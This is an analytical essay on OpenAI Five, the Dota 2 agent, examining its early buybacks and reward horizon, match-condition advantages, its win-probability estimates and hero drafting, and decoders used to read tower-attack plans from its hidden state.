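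The earliest version of this remark seems to be in The Verge's match-day report, *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories*. It attributes to Brockman the view that OpenAI Five prefers strategies that favour short-term gain, and says that this reveals a weakness in long-term planning. The remark is not in quotation marks, so the point about planning could be the reporter's own. The Verge presents the remark as a general one, while Player.One ties it more closely to the buybacks. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* credits The Verge for its account of the early revivals, so the coverage has fewer independent sources than it seems to.

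Both The Verge and Player.One reproduce a tweet in which Brockman wrote that in test games "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose". He gave no reason for the buybacks. The pattern is weak evidence that buybacks work. OpenAI Five was by then winning nearly all its games, so humans would have lost after almost anything it did.

### Testing the short-term explanation

The training horizon offers a way to test whether OpenAI Five bought back for the sake of short-term gains. A reward n timesteps away counts for γⁿ of its value. These weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the length of a timestep, T, converts the sum into game time. With T = 0.133 seconds and γ = 1 − 1/6300, the final setting,

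H = T / (1 − γ) = 0.133 × 6300 ≈ 840 seconds

A delayed reward then has the following weights at OpenAI Five's first and last horizons and at Rerun's final horizon of 360 seconds.

| Delay | H = 60 s | H = 360 s | H = 840 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 37% | 85% | 93% |
| 5 minutes | 0.7% | 43% | 70% |
| 10 minutes | under 0.01% | 19% | 49% |
| 20 minutes | under 0.01% | 4% | 24% |

With the 840-second horizon, a reward loses half its weight in a little under ten minutes. In June 2018, the longest half-life OpenAI cited from earlier work was 46 seconds. A half-life of almost ten minutes rules out the simplest form of the explanation, that training ignored whatever happened after the next fight. If an early buyback left a hero short of items five minutes later, the resulting losses still counted for 70% of their full weight.

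Training could also make use of distant rewards. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with horizons of up to 12 minutes. Agents trained with longer horizons won more often against the starting version, though the gains tapered off.

But even with a long horizon, some rewards were short-term. Ten minutes into the first OG game, the end was 28 minutes away, so the result was discounted to about 13% of its full value. After OpenAI subtracted the other team's reward, a win was worth 5 and a loss −5, so the difference between them at that moment came to about 1.3. A single outermost tower falling then was worth 1.35. A buyback that saved one tower could therefore outweigh a sizeable drop in the chance of winning.

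The gold reward also favoured buybacks, because heroes were rewarded for gaining gold but not penalised for spending it. A buyback let a hero fight and earn again at once, while the harm came mostly later, through weaker items and lost fights. Brockman's reported remark could therefore be right about the behaviour even though the horizon was long.

It's also uncertain how well the policy learned those later drawbacks. OpenAI processed games in segments of about 34 seconds and used the value function's estimate for everything after each segment. If the value function underestimated the drawbacks of an early buyback, the policy would have too. Rerun overtook OpenAI Five with a horizon of only 360 seconds, so the longest horizon may not have changed much.

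The best way to test whether the early buybacks were sound would be to replay many games from the moment a hero dies, allowing buyback in half of them and blocking it in the rest. If blocking it lowered the win rate, the early buybacks were sound. If OpenAI Five won as often without buyback but ended up with fewer towers and less gold, the shaped reward would be the likelier explanation for the early buybacks.

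### Whether the conditions won the games

Even where the policy had learned a behaviour, critics could object that it worked only because OpenAI Five had advantages no human team has.

One complaint was that OpenAI Five saw everything at once. OpenAI replied that the system couldn't see through the fog of war and sometimes knew less than a person. It had no direct information about where Shrapnel, an ability that damages everyone in an area, had landed, so heroes would wander in and leave after taking damage. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the system saw more at once than people do, but doubt that this matters much for comparisons between them. They report no test of this, such as hiding whatever a human player would have off screen. According to their change log, they removed what they called "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, so the earlier Benchmark version may well have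 received something that a human couldn't see.

The average reaction times, 217 milliseconds for OpenAI Five and about 250 for people, oversimplify the comparison. OpenAI Five looked only at every fourth frame, and the game kept running while the network worked out its response, so it took five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, to act on a new event. This delay was partly a handicap for fairness, but letting the game and the network run at the same time also saved computing power. The human figure comes from laboratory tests, and people probably react more slowly during a match.

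In the Reddit thread, the user Decency pointed out that people's reactions also vary, and players have to allow for that. The hero Lion, for example, needs 300 milliseconds to cast a stun. OpenAI Five's slowest reaction was 267 milliseconds, so in principle it could always defend itself in time, while a person with the same average would sometimes be late. When another user asked whether OpenAI would slow its reactions, nadipity replied that the real advantage was a lack of surprise, and that humans almost always won when both sides were racing for something they expected. nadipity thereby conceded much of the complaint, because ambushes depend on surprise. The reply also implies that slowing every reaction by the same amount wouldn't make the contest even.

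The couriers were a bigger advantage, at least in August 2018. A reader commenting on Dotabuff, a Dota 2 website, complained that a private, invincible courier for every hero let the bots heal constantly and spared them decisions that a team normally has to make together. OpenAI changed to one courier per team on 18 August and lost both its games at The International days later. The courier change doesn't necessarily explain the losses. OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* (2018) described these opponents as far stronger than the Benchmark team, and the heroes and the version of Dota 2 had changed too. Later results show that OpenAI Five didn't need the extra couriers to win, since from October on it won twelve games in a row against professional teams with one courier per side.

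The limit of 17 heroes is harder to dismiss. The Register objected that it simplified the game, and Decency calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 teams of five, compared with about 168 million for the full roster. When choosing the heroes, OpenAI began with ones it expected to be easy to learn, such as those that attack from a distance and have straightforward abilities.

OpenAI replied that adding heroes would mostly require more engineering and training. In early tests, an agent training with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one with 17. The team said that most of the added heroes soon reached roughly 3,000 to 5,000 on Dota 2's rating scale, though it had not fully checked its theory that skills carried over from the original heroes. These results suggest that OpenAI Five could have learned more heroes, but they don't show whether its pressing style would still work against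 opponents who could choose any hero to counter it.

nadipity said that OpenAI wasn't aiming for an exactly even contest. Humans had advantages as well, since they could learn from one game to the next and knew they were facing a machine. The team was more interested in how two such different routes had led to a somewhat similar way of playing. The wins support that comparison only for the restricted game.

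### What OpenAI's staff missed

OpenAI's developers had the source code and training records and could change the system, but they also misjudged what it was doing. While testing the 2017 bot during that year's International, they noticed it losing a lot of health at the start of each game and wondered whether to go back to an older version. Then they saw that it played superbly for the rest of the game. The bot was taking damage to bait its opponent into a bad attack.

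Some of OpenAI Five's apparent failures to learn turned out to be omissions by OpenAI's team. For example, OpenAI Five never shot down the homing missile fired by the hero Gyrocopter, although the target's side can do so. OpenAI's team took a significant amount of time to realise that they hadn't given the system a way to see or attack the missile. FakePsyho, a team member, said it was often hard to tell whether something was too difficult for the AI or whether "humans did something wrong". Another of his examples was that OpenAI Five preferred to destroy what the team considered the wrong kind of barracks first. He allowed for a small chance that the team was mistaken about that too.

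Berner and colleagues collected more cases in an appendix titled "Bloopers". In the last days before The International, they repeatedly changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, hoping for a sudden improvement. They later concluded that human intuition under time pressure was a poor way to choose it. The agent that lost in August 2018 had just been trained with these changes, which is one more reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from its defeats.

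Divine Rapier is a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. OpenAI Five had learned to play with it without obvious trouble, but Rerun got worse when it began using the item and improved again once OpenAI banned it. The researchers suspect that this was because OpenAI Five encountered the item only after its team spirit had reached 1. Rerun's team spirit was still lower, so losing a Rapier may have caused wilder swings in each hero's reward. They did not test this explanation.

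Early on, OpenAI briefly varied team spirit from game to game and gave the network its current value through a set of 128 learned numbers. It dropped the idea but left the numbers in place, and training kept adjusting them for months even though they no longer carried any information. While tracking down an unrelated fault, a team member set all 128 to zero, and the agent began winning about 55% of its games against the unaltered version.

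Random changes to the same numbers made the agent worse. With the numbers set to zero, the agent won more games but collected about the same shaped reward, which the team believed was why training had missed the improvement. They never found out why setting the numbers to zero helped.

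## What the win-probability estimates told observers

In late June 2018 OpenAI added an output to OpenAI Five's network that estimated its team's chance of winning, to see what the network was predicting during a game. Observers could compare these estimates with the results of games, which made them easier to check than remarks about boldness or selflessness. OpenAI showed the estimates at its public matches, where they sometimes contradicted the experts, and also used them to choose heroes.

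### How the network learned to estimate its chances

OpenAI attached a small network that turned the thousands of numbers in OpenAI Five's hidden state into an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the team's chance of winning. Correct answers to train the network on were hard to get because OpenAI Five trained on segments of about 30 seconds while the games were still running. Every moment in a finished game can be labeled 1 if the team won and 0 if it lost, but most of the training data arrived before anyone knew the result.

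Berner and colleagues got around this by using the network's later estimates in place of the missing result. Every timestep in a segment gets the same label, y:

- y = 1 if this is the last segment of the game and the team wins
- y = 0 if this is the last segment and the team loses
- y = ŷ(t₂) in any other segment, where ŷ(t₂) is the network's own estimate at the segment's end

Suppose a very short game has only three segments, and the team wins.

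| Segment | Estimate at the end of the segment | Label for the whole segment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Third | Game over | 1 |

Only the third label contains information about the result. Training moves the estimates in the third segment towards 1. The second segment ends where the third begins, so the estimate at that point rises too, perhaps from 0.60 to 0.65. When a later game passes through a similar position, its second segment gets the label 0.65. Over many games, the effect of the result reaches the first segment.

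Lost games pull the estimates down in the same way. If the team wins seven out of ten games that reach a certain position just before the end, the estimate for that position settles near the average of its labels, 0.7. If an earlier position leads to this one half the time and to a position with an estimate of 0.4 the other half, its estimate settles near 0.55.

A real game has many more segments. The first game against OG lasted 38 minutes, or about 67 segments, so the estimate at the start depended on a long chain of later estimates. Errors in later estimates can affect earlier ones, just as results do. Berner and colleagues write that the method still gave "a degree of calibration and accuracy", but they give no figures for either.

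The win-probability estimate also differs from the value function in that it doesn't discount the future. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, applied a discount to predictions of other events, such as attacks on towers, so that distant events counted for less, but they didn't apply it to winning. With the same discount, a certain win ten minutes away would have appeared as about 0.7%, which would be useless to a spectator trying to tell who was ahead.

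Berner and colleagues list the win-probability estimate among the outputs that weren't needed for play or training. However, when training corrected the estimate, it also adjusted the hidden state's parameters by a very small amount. OpenAI kept this arrangement "for historical reasons".

### Three games in August 2018

The Benchmark on 5 August was the first public test of the estimates. For each game against the team of commentators and former professionals, OpenAI reported an estimate made after the draft and before play began.

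| Game | Estimate before play | Result for OpenAI Five | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Win | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 76.2% | Win | 0.0566 |
| 3 | 2.9% | Loss | 0.0008 |

The first estimate was the surprising one, because human observers thought the two line-ups were about even. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose OpenAI Five's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose badly. GosuGamers called the result a greedy line-up entirely of cores, the heroes who need the most gold. The estimate of OpenAI Five's chance of winning later rose as high as 17%, but the team lost after almost 36 minutes.

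A common way to score such forecasts is to take the difference between each estimate and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), square it, and average the squares:

[(1 − 0.95)² + (1 − 0.762)² + (0 − 0.029)²] / 3 ≈ 0.02

Lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the estimates did far better than guessing.

The published games don't establish that the win-probability estimates were calibrated. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, teams win about 76% of the games in which they are given a 76% chance. OpenAI published one game with an estimate near 76%, one near 95% and one near 3%, and one game at each level is too few to measure how often a team wins from there.

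The low score was also partly due to luck. If all three estimates were exactly right, the favoured side would have a 0.95 × 0.762 × 0.971, or about 70%, chance of winning all three games. But if the estimates were much too confident and the favourite's true chance was only 75% in each game, the favourite would still win all three 42% of the time, and the estimates would get the same excellent score. A forecaster who said 99%, 99% and 1% would have scored even better, without necessarily knowing any more about Dota 2.

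The games aren't equally informative. The audience's hero picks made trouble in the third game easy to predict without a neural network. The first game is better evidence, since the estimate differed from the experts' view and the result favored the estimate. It's still one game, though, and all three involved the same five human players. Four days later, OpenAI Five lost two of its three drafted games against Team Secret, so it would be useful to know the estimates after those drafts. If they were also around 95%, the method would look a good deal worse.

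The rise to 17% in the third game gives another rough check on the estimates. If they are calibrated, teams that reach 17% should win 17% of the time. Teams that start at 2.9% should win only 2.9% of their games, so they should reach 17% in at most 2.9/17 of them, or about one in six. The rise was therefore a little surprising. It may have been chance, or the human team may have used its advantage less well than another copy of OpenAI Five would have.

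### Using the estimate to choose heroes

OpenAI Five's policy never learned to draft. In training, the system gave each team five random heroes, and the policy learned to play whatever it got. OpenAI had added the win-probability output before thinking of using it for drafting. The staff then realised they could create the first frame of a game with any two line-ups and look at the estimate. They did this for every possible match-up and had a drafting program working within a week.

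With a pool of 17 heroes, the number of match-ups is

C(17, 5) × C(12, 5) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k heroes from n. OpenAI Five gets any five of the 17, and its opponents get any five of the remaining 12. At the Benchmark there were 18 heroes and about 11 million match-ups. OpenAI later removed the hero Lich because a game update had changed his abilities significantly.

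Five million estimates are few enough to calculate in advance. But teams take turns choosing in a draft, so the program also has to account for the opponents' next choices. It uses minimax, which assumes the opponents will always make the choice that most reduces its team's chance of winning.

Suppose OpenAI Five has one hero left to choose, and the humans will then choose their last. If OpenAI Five picks hero A, its estimated chance of winning will be between 48% and 62%, depending on the humans' choice. If it picks hero B, the estimate will be between 55% and 57%. Minimax chooses hero B because the lowest estimate is 55%, compared with 48% for hero A. The program makes earlier choices in the same way, working backwards from the completed line-ups.

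Before the first game against OG, this method put OpenAI Five's chance of winning at 52.8%. The estimate was above 50% mainly because OpenAI Five was playing Radiant, the side of the map with a reputation among Dota 2 players for being slightly easier to win from. The estimates were consistent with that reputation, at 54% for Radiant if it picked first and 53% if it picked second.

OG then took Earthshaker with the first pick, and Berner and colleagues report that the estimate jumped to 65.1%. OG's second and third picks raised it further, and the last two left it unchanged. The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019), a report on the match, gives slightly different figures of 64.3% after Earthshaker and 67.6% after the whole draft.

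The Game Haus noticed that the drafting phases favoured OpenAI Five throughout the series. This is partly because minimax calculates the win probability as if the humans will make the best possible reply. The estimate stays the same if they do and rises if they choose anything else. The program's own picks don't change it, because the program always makes the choice used in the calculation. The estimate could therefore never fall during a draft, no matter how well OG chose.

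The "best possible reply" is the best according to OpenAI Five's table of estimates, which rates some heroes unusually. A rise of 12.3 percentage points after a single pick therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OG made a terrible mistake.

### Sniper and Earthshaker

Berner and colleagues used the drafting estimates to see which heroes OpenAI Five rated highly. It rated Sniper highly, as human players do within this pool of heroes, but rated Earthshaker low, contrary to what human players generally think.

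OpenAI Five didn't learn its hero preferences from human drafts. It won more often in self-play when it had Sniper, and its win-probability estimates reflected that. Its agreement with human players about Sniper therefore seems to have arisen independently, though the scripted item orders drew on human guides and may have helped some heroes more than others.

Earthshaker's value was low because OpenAI Five had trouble in training with Fissure, his wall of rock. The low estimate was accurate for Earthshaker as OpenAI Five played him, but it didn't measure how good he would be when played by a professional who knew where to put the wall.

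OG's first pick therefore probably reduced its chance of winning by less than the estimated 12.3 points. It may not have reduced it at all, and Earthshaker could even have been a good choice against an opponent that had difficulty with Fissure. OG lost the game, but it might have lost with any hero, so the result doesn't show whether the pick was a mistake.

Riki, OG's fourth pick, raises the opposite possibility. The table ranked him as the best choice available, but Berner and colleagues point out that humans play Riki very differently from OpenAI Five, so OG could have picked him for reasons unrelated to his ranking. WIN.gg noted that OpenAI Five had struggled with ambushes at The International. If any of that weakness remained, the table couldn't show how much OG might gain from it, because the estimates came from games in which both teams had the same weakness.

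Observers also tried to work out OpenAI Five's general strategy from its drafting estimates. After the Benchmark, gwern noted on Reddit that the system had estimated from the start that it was almost certain to win the first game, and that it rated the hero Shadow Fiend low. gwern thought that this, together with the training method, might point to a bias towards the early game. Another user asked whether favouring the early game could simply be optimal play, and gwern agreed that it could.

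One can't distinguish between those explanations from a single draft estimate, but the full table would allow a better attempt. Each hero appears on OpenAI Five's side in 1,441,440 of the 4,900,896 match-ups, so one could average the estimates for each hero's match-ups and rank the 17 heroes. If the top heroes were mostly ones who are strong early, gwern's suspicion would look more plausible, though those heroes might really be the strongest in a pool this small.

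The drafting program's pauses between picks also gave people a misleading impression. During the OG match, the commentator Sheever asked why OpenAI Five paused as if it were thinking. Brooke Chan, an OpenAI developer, explained that the program chose instantly and that OpenAI had added the pause so the human players wouldn't feel rushed.

### The first game against OG

Berner and colleagues plotted the win-probability estimate throughout the first OG game. It dropped about five minutes in, after OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in close succession. About 18 minutes in, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered its team in the middle lane. The estimate then passed 95%, with 20 minutes left in the game.

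The people watching saw the game very differently. The Game Haus thought OG was dominant just before the fight, because the team had killed the hero Sven and destroyed a top-lane tower. After the 95% estimate was announced, one commentator told his partner, ODPixel, that "from our human perspective, this is an even game", according to the undated article *The OpenAI Five*. ODPixel agreed. The game also seemed even up to the middle in gwern's live notes.

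The next two minutes made 95% look much more reasonable. OpenAI Five destroyed the two remaining towers in front of OG's base in the middle lane and then both barracks, whose loss strengthens the enemy's creeps. This damage was already likely when the estimate appeared, because three of OG's heroes were dead and all of OpenAI Five's were together. The commentators may have been judging the game by what had happened so far, such as each side's gold and kills, while the estimate reflected what usually happens next from such a position.

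That explains the disagreement after the fight better than the one before it. Berner and colleagues describe the fight as turning the game "from good to great", so OpenAI Five's estimate was evidently already favourable when The Game Haus thought OG was dominant. The estimate may have reflected an advantage the humans overlooked. Or it may have been too optimistic, and OpenAI Five then won a fight it could easily have lost. OpenAI Five's eventual win doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, since a team with a 50% chance at that point would also have won half the time.

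The humans had one clear advantage in judging the position, because spectators can see both teams and the estimate used only what OpenAI Five's own heroes could see. If three OG heroes were waiting in the fog, the commentators might see them when the network's input didn't show them. So when the estimate turned out better than the commentators' judgment, it was based on less information about where everyone was. But the network took in everything visible to its team at once, which no commentator can do.

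### The same game replayed through Rerun

OpenAI checked the curve by replaying the same recorded game through different versions of Rerun, the agent it had trained from scratch after the OG match. The versions ranged from the start of Rerun's training to version 56,000, near the end. The researchers compared each version's estimates with those of the original OpenAI Five.

The estimates from version 5,000, when Rerun was still a weak player, already gave some indication of which situations led to a win. Raiman and colleagues note that the early versions' estimates of OpenAI Five's chances were less confident. With more training the curves moved closer to the original, until those from the last versions rose and fell in a similar pattern. Berner and colleagues compare this to people learning the game. Even a spectator with little experience can use simple clues to see who is ahead, and experts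 do so more accurately.

If Rerun gives a similar curve, the original probably wasn't a quirk of one network's parameters. OpenAI Five had gone through more than twenty rounds of surgery, which might have introduced oddities into its estimates like those in the leftover team spirit numbers, but Rerun had no such history. The gradual convergence also suggests that the networks learned the pattern from playing, since the early versions didn't yet have it.

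Two networks' estimates can agree and both be wrong. Rerun had the same architecture as OpenAI Five, learned from the same kind of reward, and trained only against current and past copies of itself. It also learned to estimate its chances of winning from labels assigned by the same rule. An error from any of these shared features would probably appear in both curves.

This could have happened with Earthshaker. If Rerun also had trouble with Fissure, it too would have learned that teams with Earthshaker tend to lose. Both agents would then have overestimated their chances against OG's line-up, and the close match between their estimates would hide the mistake. Agreement with a forecaster built differently would be stronger evidence. For example, one could fit a statistical model to thousands of professional games and check whether it also favoured OpenAI Five before the fight at 18 minutes.

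The comparison also covers only one game, which OpenAI Five won, and a method that was generally too optimistic would do well on such a game. Replaying the two defeats at The International, or some of the 42 Arena losses, would be more revealing because it would show how early the estimates fell. If both agents' estimates stayed high until their base was collapsing, the agreement between them would be a reason to doubt the estimates.

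### Whose chances the number describes

The win-probability estimate was trained on games in which both teams used OpenAI Five's current policy or an older version of it. An estimate of 65% therefore means roughly that OpenAI Five would win 65% of the time if a copy of itself took over the other team. The network's input doesn't indicate whether the opponents are amateurs or the world champions.

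The estimates for the OG match compared line-ups on the assumption that both sides were equally skilled, so they look strange as predictions of the match. OpenAI Five had won its last ten games against professional teams. Anyone who knew that would have given it more than 52.8% before the first draft, even allowing for OG being stronger than those teams. The estimate was about 70% after the first draft and, according to gwern's notes, about 60% after the second. These numbers did not measure whether OpenAI Five was better than OG, which was what most spectators cared about.

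The same assumption affects the estimates during a game. If the opponents are weaker than OpenAI Five, they will waste some of their advantages, and the estimate will tend to rise as they do. Calibrated estimates shouldn't drift on average, because any expected change should already be included in the current estimate. A steady upward drift over many games against humans would therefore show how much worse the humans were playing than OpenAI Five's copies. If the humans were better at something, such as using Fissure, the estimates would tend to be too high at the start.

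The estimate is also a single number with no reasons attached. Berner and colleagues connected the fall at five minutes with the three deaths by looking at the replay. Their explanation is convincing because losing three heroes at once is obviously bad, but it relies on the same knowledge of Dota 2 that commentators use. When the estimate changes less, during a quiet part of the game, a dozen things might have happened within a few seconds, and the curve wouldn't show which of them mattered.

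Changing one thing at a time can help show what contributes to an estimate. With the drafting table, researchers can replace Earthshaker with another hero, keep the other nine the same, and look up the new estimate. This is harder in the middle of a game because the estimate also depends on the hidden state, which carries traces of what the network has already seen. If researchers brought a dead hero back to life only in the current frame, the hidden state could still contain information about the death. They would also have to edit the earlier frames and run the network through them again.

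Even a complete explanation of the estimate wouldn't explain the hero's actions, because the policy computes those from the hidden state through separate outputs, without using the win probability. OpenAI Five never abandoned games, whatever the estimate was, so OpenAI's statement that its system "played on despite the bad odds" in the third Benchmark game isn't evidence of determination. The estimate does show that the hidden state contained information about who was likely to win. To find out what else it contained, researchers trained further outputs to predict things like attacks and deaths.

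### Announcing the odds during a game

During matches, OpenAI occasionally posted the current estimate in the game's chat, where the opposing players could read it. In the middle of the first game against OG, the message read, "We estimate the probability of winning to be above 95%," and the crowd laughed in surprise.

According to The Game Haus, these messages appeared at seemingly random moments when the estimate passed some threshold. In that game, the first message gave a figure above 80% after only a couple of minutes, and the last gave one above 99%. The curve OpenAI published later clearly shows a fall at about five minutes. The figures The Game Haus lists leave out this fall, so anyone who followed only those figures would think OpenAI Five's position had improved throughout.

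When OG's players thought they were doing well, they asked in the chat for a new win probability, which delighted the commentators. The answer, 95%, came less than a minute later. The Game Haus called the win-probability announcements trash talk and pointed out that such talk can distract human players, who may stop to type a reply or chase whoever is annoying them. A viewer discussing the match under gwern's notes complained that OG kept chatting and didn't seem to be taking the game seriously.

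Viewers were already joking about the messages in 2018. One Dotabuff commenter imagined the bots announcing a 99.99% chance of winning thanks to "the current toxic Dota 2 community". In the third Benchmark game, OpenAI Five's heroes kept reporting their poor chances in the chat, which must have encouraged the human team.

In a Reddit thread started by gwern, one viewer of OpenAI Five's first game at The International said they missed the win-probability estimates, which OpenAI hadn't shown during the game. They thought that commentators and spectators needed the estimates, but didn't mind OpenAI hiding them from the opposing players, "since it alters how the human team plays".

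Nobody measured that effect, and neither OG's questions in the chat nor the viewer's opinion shows that a message ever changed a result. Such an effect would still matter for interpreting the estimates, because the network learned to predict games between copies of itself, which have no morale. A message saying 95% could lead a human team to give up on a game it might still have saved, which would help the forecast come true, or it could make the team more careful, which would make the forecast less accurate. Showing the numbers only to the audience, as the viewer suggested, would have avoided both problems.

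## Reading plans from OpenAI Five's internal state

In an appendix on what their agents understood, Berner and colleagues ask whether OpenAI Five plans its attacks on towers or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. The footage can look the same whether the heroes set out for a tower a minute earlier or were nearby with nothing better to attack. The win-probability estimate doesn't help, because a fallen tower improves the team's chances whether or not the agent planned the attack.

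After the Benchmark in August 2018, OpenAI released a video with highlighted boxes showing where an extra output of the network predicted the hero Sven would be in six seconds. OpenAI presented the boxes as some insight into the model's planning. But six seconds is only 45 timesteps, and a hero walking down a lane will probably still be walking down it by then, so his position and direction are almost enough to predict where he will be. Distinguishing a plan from a passing opportunity requires looking further ahead, which Raiman and colleagues tried to do in 2019.

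### How the decoders worked

Raiman and colleagues reasoned that OpenAI Five could hardly stick to a course of action for long without using its memory, so if it made plans, its hidden state should contain information about them. To find that information, they trained decoders, small networks that take a hero's hidden state as input and predict something about the rest of the game.

Some decoders predicted events, such as the hero reaching a certain part of the map, the hero helping to destroy a particular enemy building, or the enemy destroying one of the team's own buildings. Others predicted amounts, such as future gold or the rewards from future kills. One predicted how the hero would rank in wealth among its teammates at the end of the game. OpenAI used this prediction in its hand-written shopping rules to assign the buying of wards and other shared items, a job that human teams leave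 to their poorest heroes.

A decoder learns by comparing its predictions with labels based on what happened later in the game. For an event, the label at timestep t is

yₜ = max(γ·yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens at the next timestep and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The rule works backwards from the event. The label is 1 just before the event, 0.9989 one timestep earlier, and a little smaller at each timestep before that. An event 60 seconds away is 450 timesteps away, so its label is

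(1 − 1/900)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

| Time until the event | Label |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 0.47 |
| 5 minutes | 0.08 |

A hero can visit the same part of the map several times. The "max" in the rule makes the label depend only on the next visit, because that visit always has the largest value.

For rewards, the later ones should count too, since two kills are worth more than one. The rule therefore adds them up:

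yₜ = γ·yₜ₊₁ + xₜ

This time xₜ is the size of the reward at that timestep. If a hero will receive two rewards of size 1, one in 60 seconds and the other in 90 seconds, the label is 0.61 + 0.47 = 1.08.

If a tower will fall a minute from now, the current training segment may end too early to show it, so the label can't come from that segment. As with the win-probability estimate, Raiman and colleagues instead used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the segment. If the segment ends in 20 seconds and the decoder predicts 0.7 then, the current label is 0.85 × 0.7, or about 0.59. They could have taken true labels from saved games, but worried that a decoder trained this way might work poorly on new games or miss how the agent reconsiders its initial plan.

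Training these decoders did not change the main network, unlike training the win-probability estimate. Anything a decoder found in the hidden state, such as information about upcoming tower attacks, was therefore there because of what OpenAI Five had learned for other purposes.

### What the predictions mean

Berner and colleagues warn against reading the building predictions as probabilities, because a decoder's output combines how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. An output of 0.61 could mean that the hero is certain to help destroy a tower in 60 seconds, has a 78% chance of doing so in 30 seconds and no chance at any other time, or has a 61% chance of doing so immediately.

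A rising prediction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has become more committed to an attack. Even if a hero is certain to attack from the moment it starts walking, the decoder's output should climb from 0.61 to 1 during the last minute because the attack is getting closer. A sudden jump or drop is better evidence of a change in commitment, since time alone can't cause one.

To measure how well the decoders worked, Raiman and colleagues turned their outputs into yes-or-no predictions. They chose a threshold using 4,000 self-play games, then counted any output above it as a "yes" in 1,000 other games. They reported recall, the share of real events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms:

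F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "yes" predictions that are correct. A decoder that always predicted an attack would have perfect recall but poor precision, and so a low F1 score.

The researchers repeated the test with hidden states from different points in training. Predictions of the team's own attacks on buildings were best around version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. These version numbers are consistent with Rerun rather than the original OpenAI Five, which had gone through about 220,000 versions by April 2019.

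Rerun was still far from its best at version 10,000. Its skill rating rose from 210 at version 15,000 to 258 at version 54,000, so it got much better at Dota 2 after its attacks had stopped becoming easier to predict. Perhaps it learned early where to attack and spent the rest of training learning how to make those attacks succeed. Or its plans may have kept improving while its opponents, which were copies of itself, got better at disrupting them. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

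Raiman and colleagues also looked for the earliest moment at which a decoder correctly predicted each attack. They report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, with attacks predictable earlier in later versions of OpenAI Five. In nadipity's Reddit thread, Raiman had said that OpenAI Five committed to specific towers 60 to 90 seconds in advance.

The range partly reflects how the researchers built the test. With γ at 1 − 1/900, even a perfect decoder would first reach 0.5 about 83 seconds before an attack, so a threshold of 0.5 would rule out correct warnings earlier than that. A lower threshold would allow earlier warnings but also more false alarms. Raiman and colleagues don't give their threshold, and their plot of the earliest correct predictions leaves out false alarms made equally early. The plot shows that information about some attacks was available a minute ahead, but not how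 often predictions made that early were right.

### Similar actions

In a separate test, Raiman and colleagues examined the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it learns to represent each action, item and ability. They compared pairs of embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average across all pairs stayed around 0.03 throughout training. Pairs of actions that Dota 2 players would consider similar started out no closer than the rest, but they became clearly more similar within about 5,000 versions of the network, and their similarity levelled off around version 30,000.

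OpenAI never told the network which actions had similar effects, so it must have learned this from playing. The researchers chose the pairs in advance from their knowledge of the game, so the result is good evidence for those pairs but doesn't show how the network groups everything else. The result is also little evidence of planning, because a policy that only reacts to its current situation would benefit just as much from treating two similar items alike.

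### Tower attacks against OG

For the first game against OG, Berner and colleagues plotted every hero's predictions for OG's buildings. In several cases the decoders predicted that all five heroes would join an attack, and all five did. In a few others the decoders left out one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere on the map when the attack came. The predictions therefore differed between heroes, although a hero's position could explain much of the difference.

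Raiman and colleagues drew the predictions on the game map. Red lines connected heroes to buildings they were predicted to attack within 60 seconds, and green lines connected them to places they were predicted to reach in that time. At one point in the first game, the red lines pointed to OG's towers in the middle lane. Fifty-five seconds later, OpenAI Five was about to destroy those towers, and red lines also pointed to towers inside OG's base. OpenAI Five attacked the base towers 29 seconds later.

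In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. The team approached it within 27 seconds, and the predictions extended to a tower on the left side of OG's base. 36 seconds later, an OG hero came to defend that tower, and the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

Berner and colleagues describe two more interrupted attacks from the first game. In one, OpenAI Five's Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked the outermost tower in the bottom lane, and the decoders' predictions that they would help destroy it rose. OG's heroes chased the pair away, and the predictions fell to zero. OpenAI Five's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later without the pair's help. In the other, all five of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked the second tower in the middle lane. Just before it fell, a few OG heroes arrived to save it, and most of OpenAI Five's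 heroes chased them well away from the tower. The predictions for those heroes dropped.

The interrupted attacks are more informative than the completed ones because both towers fell soon afterwards. The decoders' predictions still dropped for the heroes who left. If the decoders had detected only that a tower was in danger, those predictions should have stayed high, so the hidden state contained information about what each hero was about to do as well as about the tower.

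It's less clear that a plan had changed. OG's heroes came into view at about the same time, and anyone watching could have guessed that two heroes under attack would leave. Berner and colleagues say only that the pair "plan perhaps to kill" the tower. When most of the team abandoned an almost destroyed tower to chase enemy heroes, it acted roughly as we would expect an agent to act if it took whatever opportunity came up.

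### Fight or flight

Raiman and colleagues also used the decoders to interpret fights. If a hero moves away from a teammate's fight, a spectator may not know whether the hero is escaping or heading somewhere else. They proposed combining the predicted destination with predictions of kills and deaths to tell whether a move was aggressive, defensive or neither.

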